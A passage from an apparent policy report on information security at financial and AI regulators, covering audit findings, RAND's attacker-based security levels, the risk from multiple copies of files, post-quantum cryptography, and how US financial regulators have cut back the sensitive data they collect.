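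The bureau replied that the report gave a misleading impression of lax security, because many of the 35 systems were very low-risk and contained none of its data. The inspector general answered that the bureau's own list classed most of them as moderate risk and that some held supervisory information. The bureau has a point about the expired authorisations, which don't in themselves let an intruder in. But it was also still running critical programs whose makers no longer issued security fixes, and intruders can get in through such software.

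Officials had signed 19 of the 21 memos before February 2025, so the loss of contractors can't explain those 19. The bureau complained that the inspector general had never questioned the practice before. The inspector general said the office had raised concerns in 2024, but about only one system. The rating may therefore have fallen because of closer scrutiny as well as weaker security.

The CFPB's security team shrank, but the volume of files it held did not. In March 2026, the bureau moved out of regional offices and left computer equipment behind. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* says the equipment could have held confidential supervisory records and that the inspector general urged the bureau to secure it quickly. AI authorities also depend on yearly budgets. A developer relying on the CFPB's good rating from October 2024 would have had outdated information by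 February 2025.

### A good rating and an open file

The CFPB also shows that an agency can get a good rating while a serious weakness remains. Despite the 2023 leak through an employee's personal email, the 2024 audit concluded that the security programme "remains effective as a whole", according to a summary from a credit union supervisors' association (NASCUS's *2024 Audit of the CFPB’s Information Security Program*).

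In May 2025 the same inspector general published a narrower review of how the bureau protects supervisory information. CIGFO's *Annual Report of the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight* (2026) summarises the results. Two years after the leak, which affected 46 institutions, the bureau's guidance still didn't effectively limit who could open such information, nobody was analysing why breaches kept happening, and there was no defined process for notifying the companies affected. The good rating, given after the leak, was an average across the whole programme, so it didn't reveal the poor result for the files that companies cared about most.

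The Federal Reserve Board had a similar problem. Its examiners record their work on large banks in a system called OASIS, which about 2,500 employees could use in July 2025. The Board divides large banks into two groups, the eight that matter most to the financial system and 173 others. Federal Reserve OIG's *Results of Scoping of the Evaluation of the Board’s Practices and Controls* (2026) found that staff supervising either group could open files on both, even if their work didn't require it.

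Officials justified this by saying that examiners need information quickly and often compare how several banks handle the same problem. The inspector general accepted that such comparisons may justify giving some examiners broad access within one group, but not giving everyone access to both. OASIS also lets examiners put sensitive documents in restricted folders, but they had created them for only 193 (7%) of the 2,755 examinations and other supervisory events that began in 2024 and 2025. The Board had issued no guidance on which documents belonged in them.

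Managers responsible for OASIS warned in December 2024 that open access did too little to limit the damage from a breach. The Board expects to finish fixing the problem in June 2027, two and a half years after the warning. Limiting access to a system is much easier before thousands of people get used to working with it.

The AI Office will be tempted to make the same choice, because it has asked many developers the same security questions and will want to compare their answers. Some of the Board's staff suggested temporary access as a remedy. An official could then open all the answers for the weeks a comparison takes and lose access afterwards.

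Restrictions on access also help protect against disloyal employees. In July 2026 a court sentenced a former senior adviser at the Board to 38 months in prison for lying to investigators about sharing restricted information with Chinese intelligence operatives. That month the inspector general concluded that the Board doesn't manage insider risks effectively. The Board has no process for identifying its most critical information and no central programme for insider risks, according to Orrick's *Fed’s OIG finds insider risk management program lacks proactive, centralized controls* (2026).

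### What happens when auditors attack

FISMA reviewers mostly read documents, interview staff and check settings on a few systems. They chose 8 of 123 systems at the SEC and 3 at the CFPB. Their findings describe the agency's controls during the months of the review, but do not establish whether those controls would stop a skilled attacker. The best way to investigate that is to have testers attack the systems.

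The accounting firm Sikich reviewed the SEC's security programme and rated it ineffective, but when its testers attacked the SEC's systems from the internet, they found no flaw that would have let an outsider in. Sikich then sent fake emails to try to trick employees. The SEC's filter blocked the first messages, and the agency had to let them through for the test to continue. Of the 993 employees who received one, nine typed their username and password into a fake page, and only one of those nine reported it. If all 4,141 SEC employees responded at the same rate, an attacker would collect nearly 40 passwords.

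The SEC was therefore better protected against outside attackers than its rating suggests, although the test gives little evidence of how it would fare against more patient ones. The email campaign lasted three days, whereas the intruder at the OCC had 21 months. Contractors operate more than a third of the SEC's systems, so an attacker could also target one of them. The review was incomplete because the SEC did not provide information in time for the reviewers to finish testing seven of the 25 questions.

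A more demanding exercise uses a "red team", specialists who imitate a real attacker over a longer period. CISA ran one at the NRC in 2025, in addition to the NRC's audit. The Commerce Department's inspector general reported in 2022 that testers who started inside the Census Bureau's network had gained control of critical systems. That test started from the same situation as the real breaches at the OCC and the European Commission, where an intruder already had a working account or key. Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. The test does not show that CAISI is vulnerable, since CAISI and the Census Bureau may share few systems. An AI authority could run a similar test by giving testers an ordinary employee's account and asking them to reach a developer's file.

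### Findings that the public can't read

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress and tracks whether they follow its recommendations. By May 2024, agencies had yet to act on 567 of the 1,610 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010. *GAO Calls on Treasury CIO to Address Unresolved Cyber, IT Management Recommendations* (Collins, 2025) reports that the Treasury had 21 open recommendations on cybersecurity and IT management in August 2025.

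Outsiders often can't tell how serious the open recommendations are. A government website lists two that remain open from a FISMA audit of the Treasury's central offices, but Treasury OIG has replaced the text of both with "Sensitive But Unclassified". The SEC's inspector general blacked out part of the title of one finding. This secrecy is sensible while a weakness remains, because a published description would help attackers find it. But a bank then can't learn from the public record whether auditors had warned its supervisor about the kind of account that an intruder later used. An authority could publish the number of serious open findings and the age of the oldest, which would give attackers little help.

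### The EU institutions' own reports

In a 2022 special report, the European Court of Auditors concluded that the cybersecurity preparedness of EU institutions did not match the threats they faced. Spending on security varied widely, and some smaller bodies had no cybersecurity expert. The auditors called for binding rules, which the EU adopted in Regulation 2023/2841.

The Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board (IICB), which oversees the regulation, says institutions met all their 2025 deadlines. IICB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) provides good evidence for two of them, because institutions reported to the board on their risk-management frameworks, due in April, and their maturity assessments, due in July. The evidence is weakest for the protective measures due in September, the step that does most to keep intruders out. The board marks that deadline as met too, but acknowledges that institutions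 did not have to report specifically on it.

The maturity assessments are also less independent than FISMA reviews, because each institution is responsible for its own. Most institutions had to use the Essential Eight, an Australian model built around eight basic defences, and some found it a poor fit for their systems. The board is now revising the method and considering peer reviews, in which institutions would examine one another. It publishes no results for individual institutions. In June 2025 it helped run a phishing exercise that sent almost 98,000 emails to staff at 36 EU bodies, but its annual report does not give the number who typed in their passwords, whereas the SEC's inspector general published the equivalent figure for the SEC.

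The board had counted eight significant incidents by early November 2025, fewer than in the previous year. Either better defences or poorer detection could explain the drop. In the same year, CERT-EU issued a record number of threat alerts and was still piloting security monitoring outside office hours. An earlier assessment had found that the institutions would need about 75% more cybersecurity staff by 2027. All three attacks that the Commission disclosed in 2026 came after the September deadline, so meeting the deadlines was not enough to keep intruders out.

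### Where AI authorities fit in

None of these audits rated an AI authority separately. The AI Office is a small part of the Commission, and the IICB does not mention it. A rating for the whole Commerce Department would reveal little about CAISI, because it would also cover the census, the patent office and the weather service. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The UK's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that independent reviews of 58 critical government systems had found significant gaps, but this combined result can't show how well the institute protects what developers give it.

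Even a good rating for the parent body would leave unanswered the questions that matter most to developers, such as who can open a company's file. The Federal Reserve's inspector general answered that question in about ten months by examining a single system. An AI authority could commission the same kind of review of its case files and send the developers concerned a summary that leaves out any weaknesses not yet fixed. EU institutions don't have to repeat their general maturity assessments until July 2027, almost a year after the AI Office began asking developers how they protect their models.

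## Who would attack an AI regulator, and how strong its defences must be

Auditors compare an agency's defences with a general list of good practice. But defences that keep out an amateur can be useless against a foreign intelligence service, so an AI regulator also has to decide which attackers it wants to stop. Because there is no public record of attacks on AI regulators, it has to make that decision by reasoning about attackers' motives and costs.

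### The attackers and what they would want

Foreign states are the most skilled and patient of the likely attackers. A state could use a regulator's files to catch up with developers' training methods, but it may be more interested in developers' accounts of their defences, which would help its spies steal from the developers directly. It might also read officials' correspondence to learn which models worry them.

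Criminal groups want money, and they can get it without understanding the files by demanding payment not to publish them. They can also trade on what the files contain. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that both companies plan to sell shares to the public. Once they do, a dishonest trader would pay for a draft decision to fine either of them. Traders have already profited from unpublished earnings that hackers stole from the SEC.

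A competitor would gain from a rival's technical documentation, but breaking into a public authority is a serious crime that could ruin the company. It has safer ways to get the same knowledge, such as hiring an official who has read the file. A developer under investigation would mainly want the authority's test plans, and it has the same reasons for caution.

Insiders already have access, and they may act for money, out of a grievance or under pressure from a foreign state. Lone hackers often want to build a reputation and take whatever is easiest to reach. Some help by reporting flaws, as a researcher did with the OCC's BankNet portal.

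### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scale for matching defences to attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how developers could prevent the theft of their models. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from leading AI companies and from government. The researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in, and asked the experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. Each security level on the scale is the protection needed to stop one of those classes.

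The study didn't cover regulators, so the last column of the table is an inference from how valuable each kind of material is and who would want it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Regulator's material that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Nothing confidential |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Routine letters, documentation of outdated models |
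| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Documentation of current models, incident reports, interview notes |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Unfixed weaknesses in leading models, many developers' accounts of their defences |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights of the most advanced models |

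The scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions. The experts agreed fairly closely about what amateurs and criminals can do, but much less about what states can do. They also generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND warns that its assessments may be too low, because most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, and many national security experts said that the great majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

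Threat analysis can show whether an attacker has a motive, what an attack would cost and whether a defence is proportionate to the file it protects, but not how often attacks happen. Nobody can therefore convert "SL3" into a yearly chance of a break-in.

Developers and researchers have since adopted and extended the scale. Google DeepMind's safety framework has used the levels since 2025 to recommend security for models with dangerous abilities. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers of the most advanced models to specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is a first attempt to turn the highest level into detailed requirements. It covers data centres where companies develop AI, which have little in common with an office where officials read case files.

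RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the most useful extension for regulators, covers the methods and design knowledge behind AI systems. It lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes five separate "insight security levels". This knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to steal it. RAND calls the framework descriptive, meaning that it helps an organisation assess its protection but doesn't prescribe a level.

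### Applying the scale to a regulator

Some defences that work for model weights do little for documents. If an authority let no more than one gigabyte a day leave a protected network, a thief would need more than five years to remove a two-terabyte model, but only about seven minutes to remove a five-megabyte report. To protect documents, an authority has to rely more on limiting who can open them and on detecting unusual access.

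SL3 seems a reasonable minimum for most of what the AI Office collects, because criminals and insiders have already taken similar material from other regulators. That standard is demanding for an ordinary agency, and the Federal Reserve Board's examination system would probably not meet it, since one disloyal supervisor of large banks could open the files on all 181 of them. SL2 may be enough for material that has lost most of its value, if officials keep it separate from the rest.

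Model weights justify much stronger protection, because stealing them saves a thief the cost of training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. An operation of the size listed in the SL4 row would cost about an eighth as much as training GPT-4. The thief would still need computers to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture.

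Few ordinary agencies could credibly claim to withstand such an operation. US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security, and several of the agencies in the American audits failed reviews of much more basic controls. It is therefore safest for an AI authority not to hold the weights of leading models. Its evaluators can work on the developer's machines, perhaps using protected hardware. This doesn't apply to models whose weights are already public, since guarding another copy achieves nothing.

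### The arithmetic of copies

Each additional organisation that holds a document gives a thief another place to steal it from. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 30 organisations, such as national authorities, outside experts and law firms, hold copies of the same document, and that each has a 2% chance of a breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%.

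Breaches are not really independent, because organisations use the same software. Flaws in Accellion's file-transfer product exposed both the Reserve Bank of New Zealand and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission. In the table, each holder's yearly risk stays at about 2%, but the share of that risk that comes from a flaw affecting all 30 holders at once varies.

| Source of the risk | Chance of at least one breach | Chance that all 30 are breached at once | Average number of breaches a year |
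|---|---|---|---|
| Each holder's own weaknesses | 45% | Practically zero | 0.6 |
| Half own weaknesses, half a shared flaw | 27% | 1% | 0.6 |
| A shared flaw only | 2% | 2% | 0.6 |

When all the holders have the same document, the first theft does most of the damage, so the document is safer if breaches tend to happen together than if they happen independently. When each holds a different developer's file, this clustering doesn't change the average loss, but it creates a small chance of losing every file in one week. Breaches from real flaws are neither fully independent nor fully simultaneous, since some organisations install fixes sooner than others. A determined thief can also do better than the averages suggest by looking for the weakest holder.

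On these figures, reducing the number of copies lowers the risk more than improving each holder's security. If breaches are independent, halving the risk at each of 30 holders from 2% to 1% would lower the chance of at least one breach from 45% to 26%. Cutting the number of holders to five, each still at 2%, would lower it to just under 10%, and would probably cost less than improving security at 30 organisations.

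### Developers are breached too

Developers don't protect their secrets perfectly either. In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, disclosed that they had got into Anthropic's business systems using AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They were working under a scheme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws.

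The fullest account of Cathedral's reported breach of Anthropic is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's story. Cathedral's agents found a way in within 12 hours, through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. The researchers reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and staff messages about advanced AI models. In a draft report, Cathedral called this a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations.

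Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some business contacts and basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with its models, its AI code or its weights. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

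The company accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the scheme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's request. He considered the problem real and said Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, though many companies have the same difficulty.

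The two accounts are largely compatible. Anthropic's strongest defences seem to have protected its weights, while its everyday business software was easier to enter. This supports the regulator's objection, because the documents a regulator collects are more likely to be kept in everyday software than with the weights, so a well-run authority might store a developer's incident report more safely than the developer does.

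A developer keeps its own copy of any document it sends to the authority, so the authority's copy adds to the risk of a breach. Suppose the developer has a 5% yearly chance of losing a document and the authority has a 2% chance. If breaches are independent, the risk rises from 5% when only the developer holds the document to about 7% when both do. The authority therefore needs a reason to hold a copy that justifies the extra risk, such as having evidence that the developer can't alter.

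The known leaks of weights support this reasoning. RAND cites leaks of two models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral, and at least one of them was among the most advanced then available. Both companies had given copies to outsiders before the leaks. Meta's model appeared online in 2023 after the company shared it with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of a customer with early access.

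### Cheaper attacks

AI is reducing the labour needed for a break-in. In September 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first have access to the model's strongest cyber abilities. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) quotes an August letter in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had also spoken of months rather than years, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

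These are forecasts, and some of the companies that signed the letter sell the defences they recommend. The Cathedral intrusion and the October attack on the Commission are firmer evidence that AI tools are already effective in attacks on real organisations, but two cases are too few to show how common such attacks are.

As break-ins get cheaper, smaller authorities become worth attacking. If a break-in costs €5 million and a developer's file is worth €1 million, an attacker has no reason to target a small authority that holds one file. If AI lowers the cost to €500,000, that authority becomes a worthwhile target. It may already be one for states, because they can reuse tools and staff they have paid for and so spend little extra on each new attack.

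As attacks take fewer resources, the type of attacker also becomes a less reliable guide to the security level needed. A lone hacker whose AI agents do the work of ten specialists belongs in the SL3 row, although the 2024 scale would have put them in SL2. An authority should therefore review its chosen level at least whenever a new model has much stronger hacking abilities.

AI is also already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, as the companies noted in their letter, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An authority benefits only if it has staff who can act on what such tools find. The CFPB, which lost much of its security team in early 2025, would have had trouble doing so.

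### Files stolen now and read later

A spy agency can steal encrypted files, or record encrypted traffic between a developer and a regulator, and store them until somebody learns to break the encryption. Much of that traffic depends on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that others can monitor. Experts have long expected that powerful quantum computers, which do not yet exist, would break the most common public-key methods. Post-quantum standards replace these methods with ones designed to resist quantum computers.

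Authorities now have another reason to switch to post-quantum cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. They said the findings don't affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

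Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the flaws weaken or completely break them. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, collects outsiders' guesses, several of which point to elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used public-key method.

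In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA (the US electronic intelligence agency) and two other bodies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). If he is right, the danger comes mainly from the attackers in the SL4 and SL5 rows.

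Under a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, data is at risk if the years it must stay secret, plus the years an organisation needs to switch to new encryption, exceed the years until attackers can break the current encryption. Suppose an authority needs four years to switch and attackers need eight years to break today's encryption. A report on a flaw that the developer will fix within a year is safe, because four plus one is less than eight. Notes that identify a whistleblower may need protection for 15 years. If a spy recorded the encrypted notes today, the notes would still be sensitive for seven years after the encryption was broken.

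The most exposed information is therefore personal data, interview notes, and descriptions of buildings or networks that companies rarely rebuild. The eight-year figure is invented, and the December announcement makes any such figure less certain. If attackers needed only two years, even a short-lived secret that a developer sent shortly before the authority switched could be at risk. Re-encrypting the authority's files later wouldn't protect copies that a spy had already taken.

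Before switching, an organisation has to find out where it uses the old methods. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA advises operators to list their public-key algorithms, modernise the systems that issue and check digital keys, decide what to do about equipment they can't update, and move web connections to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts them. An AI authority's list would cover email, remote access, backups and the portal through which developers submit documents. Much of this belongs to the parent body or to cloud suppliers, so the authority has to ask them for their timetables for switching.

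The digital signatures that the Commission requires on documents also need replacing, because anyone able to forge a signature could pass off a false document as a developer's.

The official timetables are slower than the two companies'. Britain still wants organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and a 2025 EU roadmap sets the same date for high-risk uses. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, a June executive order in the United States requires the most important federal systems to adopt the new methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031. The final date for everything else is 2035.

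The new standards may not stay secure for ever either. Just before the announcements, Anthropic published separate research that makes it somewhat less confident in the mathematics behind two of them, though it found no practical way to break them. NIST (2026), the US standards body that issued them, remains confident in their security. An authority should switch anyway, but buy systems that let it replace the algorithm again without replacing the equipment. It should switch the developers' submission portal first, because the portal's traffic crosses the open internet, where a spy can record it without breaking into anything.

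## How financial regulators reduced what they collect and store

If a regulator never copies a piece of information, thieves can't steal it from the regulator. American financial regulators have argued for more than ten years about how much of companies' most valuable material they need to hold, and since 2020 they have mostly moved towards holding less. Two of the disputes, one over trading firms' source code and one over investors' identities, began well before the OCC's email breach.

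### Traders' source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervises US markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Computers place most orders in these markets, and a faulty program can do great damage before anyone stops it. In 2012, a coding error cost the securities firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. In December 2015, the CFTC proposed new controls on automated trading, including a rule that firms keep the source code of their trading programs in a repository.

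National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading* explains that the CFTC's ordinary rule on business records would have applied to the repository. Any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department could have inspected the code, and the firm would have had to produce it promptly. At the commissioners' meeting on the proposal, Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo asked whether source code was really equivalent to records of past activity, according to notes by DSG (2015). The difference matters for security because a thief can learn only what a firm did from old trading records, but can use source code to work out what the firm will do next, or run the program.

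Firms would have kept their code until an official asked for it, but traders worried about what would happen after that. To get code, the CFTC had previously needed a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can contest. WilmerHale's *CFTC Revises Proposed Reg AT* (2016) reports that many commenters wanted to keep that requirement and warned that code on government servers would be vulnerable to cyberattack. In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand for information that the commissioners had voted to approve. The CFTC's chairman, Timothy Massad, argued that this gave the agency the same tools it already had for traders who don't use algorithms (Mondaq's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal for Proposed Regulation AT*).

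Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, rejected the compromise. The CFTC had responded to concerns about theft by listing the laws that require it to keep information confidential, but he pointed out that those laws were already in force and offered little assurance. He wanted the rule to require the CFTC to read code only at the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and to return it afterwards. A week before his dissent, the OCC had disclosed that an employee had copied thousands of its files onto two portable drives before retiring and could no longer find the drives.

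Giancarlo objected mainly on legal grounds, however. A subpoena lets the owner challenge the scope, timing and manner of a demand, which a special call would not have allowed. A special call would not have been faster either, since both needed a vote. But a subpoena only makes code harder for the CFTC to obtain, and does not protect the CFTC's copy from theft. Only his proposals for reading code on site or offline, and for returning it, dealt with that risk.

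In June 2020 the commissioners of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) voted three to two to withdraw the proposed Regulation Automated Trading. The agency said in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) that it would not compel firms to disclose source code without a subpoena. It had received 100 comment letters over three rounds. It cited objections to detailed rules, to registering more firms and to bypassing the subpoena. It did not cite the risk of theft, so the withdrawal is only weak evidence that regulators change course because of security fears. The CFTC made no promise about how it would store code obtained by subpoena.

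In place of the plan, the CFTC proposed and later adopted three principles for exchanges. They require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and to tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Rostin Behnam, one of the two commissioners who opposed the withdrawal, complained that the principles were three sentences long and required nothing new of exchanges. He noted that message traffic in one important futures market had reportedly risen tenfold in the autumn of 2019 before the exchange tightened its limits. Dan Berkovitz, who also opposed the withdrawal, conceded that parts of the old plan "may have been a bridge too far" but thought much of it was worth keeping.

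An AI regulator could also rely more on controls and incident reports and less on reading source code. The comparison with trading is imperfect, though, because every order passes through an exchange, which can block a rogue program and has its own reasons to do so. No one independent of the developer plays that role between an AI model and its users.

### Investors' names in the Consolidated Audit Trail

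The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of orders and trades in US shares and options. The SEC ordered its creation in 2012 so that officials could follow an order across brokers and exchanges, which was impractical with the older, incomplete records. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, jointly own the database, and the SEC's staff can search it. The original plan required brokers to report who was behind each order. The SEC has since cut back that requirement three times.

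| Date of the rule | Customers' personal data that brokers had to report |
|---|---|
| November 2016 | Name, address, date of birth, Social Security or taxpayer number, account number |
| March 2020 | Name, address, year of birth |
| February 2025 | None for people with a Social Security or taxpayer number; names and addresses of other customers |
| January 2026 | None for any customer |

In January 2026 the SEC also ordered the deletion of personal data that brokers had already reported, whereas most of the changes at other agencies affect only future collection.

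Officials can still track a customer through a code. The broker uses a mathematical formula to convert the customer's Social Security number into another value. A separate part of the database then converts that value into a code that the broker doesn't know. The same person has the same code at every broker, so officials can notice suspicious trading spread across several accounts without learning the person's name. If they need the name, they ask a broker, who has to keep it anyway.

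The SEC's *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2025) justifies the 2025 cut by the growing skill of attackers and acknowledges that it makes supervision less efficient. Officials used to find a name by searching the database, but now they have to contact a broker and wait for an answer. To find out where a named person trades, they may have to ask every broker. Companies are also hard to identify. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), the exchanges expected regulators to identify them through an international identification number, but fewer than 1% of the 4.2 million American companies and other organisations in the database had one. Officials who know a company's tax number or a person's Social Security number can still use it to find the matching code.

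Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, opposed the 2025 cut, saying it impaired regulators' ability to understand suspicious activity and prevent market disruptions (Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Commissioner Crenshaw rejects changes to CAT*). Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the SEC has used the database to identify misconduct it could not otherwise have uncovered (Better Markets' *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT* (2025)). That is a good argument for keeping the database, but it doesn't show that it needs names, since the codes already reveal trading patterns.

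Removing names from the database could also lead regulators to rely more on electronic blue sheets, an older system they still use to request trading records from brokers. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, told the SEC that these records include Social Security numbers in plain text, so regulators could end up collecting more dangerous information than before. The SEC has urged exchanges and brokers to build a safer way to request names, but as of January 2026 it did not require one. An AI authority that plans to stop storing some information should first have a working replacement.

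The codes also have a weakness, because there are only a billion possible nine-digit Social Security numbers. The forum warned that a thief who obtained the values from the first conversion could apply the same formula to every possible number and look for matches, which an ordinary computer could do in minutes. The exchanges replied that they need these values to recognise returning customers and keep them in an isolated database that very few people can open. The SEC accepted this. An AI authority would face the same problem if it replaced interviewees' names with codes calculated from the names, because a thief with the developer's staff list could reverse the codes. Random codes would be safer, as long as the authority stored the list linking them to names separately.

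Security was not the only reason for the cuts. The database's annual cost grew from an estimated $55.8 million to more than $248 million, according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*, and in April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether to abolish it. In *Statement by Commissioner Peirce on the Costs, Risks, and Privacy Concerns*, Peirce (2026) hopes the review will lead the SEC to reconsider financial surveillance more broadly. People who object to the database's cost or intrusiveness also have reason to cite the risk of data theft. That doesn't make the risk less real, but it makes it hard to tell how much the risk alone persuaded the SEC.

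### The banks' response to the OCC breach

The OCC breach gave banks a stronger argument, because an intruder had read their supervisor's email. Some large banks stopped sending the OCC information electronically in April 2025. They were following the procedures they use when a supplier suffers a breach, according to *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators* (2025), a letter that four trade associations (SIFMA, BPI, ABA and MFA) sent to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 9 June. The OCC provided independent assurances about some of its systems, but the associations argued that it should not force banks to reconnect until the banks' own security requirements were met.

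The banks were therefore more able to resist than their legal duties suggest. They deal with their supervisor continuously, and they could delay a document or deliver it another way without refusing to provide it. An AI developer facing a formal request has fewer such options.

The associations also criticised the volume of requests. Bank staff reported an average of 100 requests before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, and said that a quarter duplicated requests from other agencies. These are the banks' own figures, and the letter doesn't explain how the associations gathered them. Removing duplicates is the least controversial way to reduce the number of copies, because the supervisors collectively lose no information.

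The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC responded on 16 July 2026 with a joint statement. The table compares it with the associations' requests.

| Request in the June 2025 letter | Answer in the July 2026 statement |
|---|---|
| Hold agencies to the security standards they set for banks | A commitment to follow the standards that already apply |
| Let banks keep sensitive data on their own systems | Possible case by case, if examiners agree |
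| Delete highly sensitive files that agencies already hold | No commitment |
| Notify banks of a breach within 72 hours | Yes, with conditions |
| Stop requesting information during a breach | No commitment |
| Combine overlapping examinations | No commitment |

The most serious gap is the lack of any commitment on old files. An intruder who broke into an agency the day after the announcement would have found the same files as the day before. The SEC, by contrast, had ordered the deletion of stored personal data six months before the announcement.

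### How the joint statement works

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) requires examiners to tell a bank at the start of an examination that it may identify information it considers highly sensitive. The agencies give four examples: network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), technical details of specific weaknesses, and plans for replacing senior managers.

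The examiners then discuss the bank's concerns with its managers and decide whether the material is highly sensitive. If it is, they can protect it by reading it at the bank, viewing it directly on the bank's systems, or accepting a redacted version or a summary. They can also tighten the rules on how the bank sends it and who can open it. A bank that disagrees can take its concerns to more senior officials. OCC's *Joint Statement on Identifying and Handling Highly Sensitive Information During Examinations* (2026) applies the procedure to community banks as well as large ones. A small bank may prefer a visit, because giving examiners remote access creates a new way into its network.

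Examiners who have read a document at the bank can still take a copy later, with their superiors' approval, if they decide they need it for the official record. Where the law allows, they may accept a redacted version or a summary instead. In the accompanying release, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), the agencies stress that they will have access to such information "at all times during an examination". A bank can therefore argue about how examiners get the information but can't refuse them access to it.

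Examiners used to receive copies of documents and then decide what mattered, but now they can read the documents first and copy only what they need as evidence. An AI authority could do the same without new legislation. Officials applying the EU AI Act's rule of strict necessity can better judge what they need after they have seen a document.

The agencies' promise to notify banks is weaker in the statement than in the release. In the release, they say they will do so within 72 hours "after discovery". Under the statement, the 72 hours start only when the agency has a reasonable basis to believe a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. The OCC confirmed the intrusion into its email on 12 February 2025, so it would have had until 15 February under the release's wording. It could arguably have waited two months under the statement's, because in mid-April it was still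 working out which banks' information the intruder had read.

The commitment is also "subject to applicable legal considerations". Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal banking agencies adopt coordinated approach to protect highly sensitive information* (2026) points out that the agencies don't define this phrase. It might cover a police request to keep an intrusion secret, but it could cover much else. An AI authority could make a firmer promise by counting its notification deadline from when it confirms an intrusion, and by warning every company with material on the affected system even before it knows what the intruder took.

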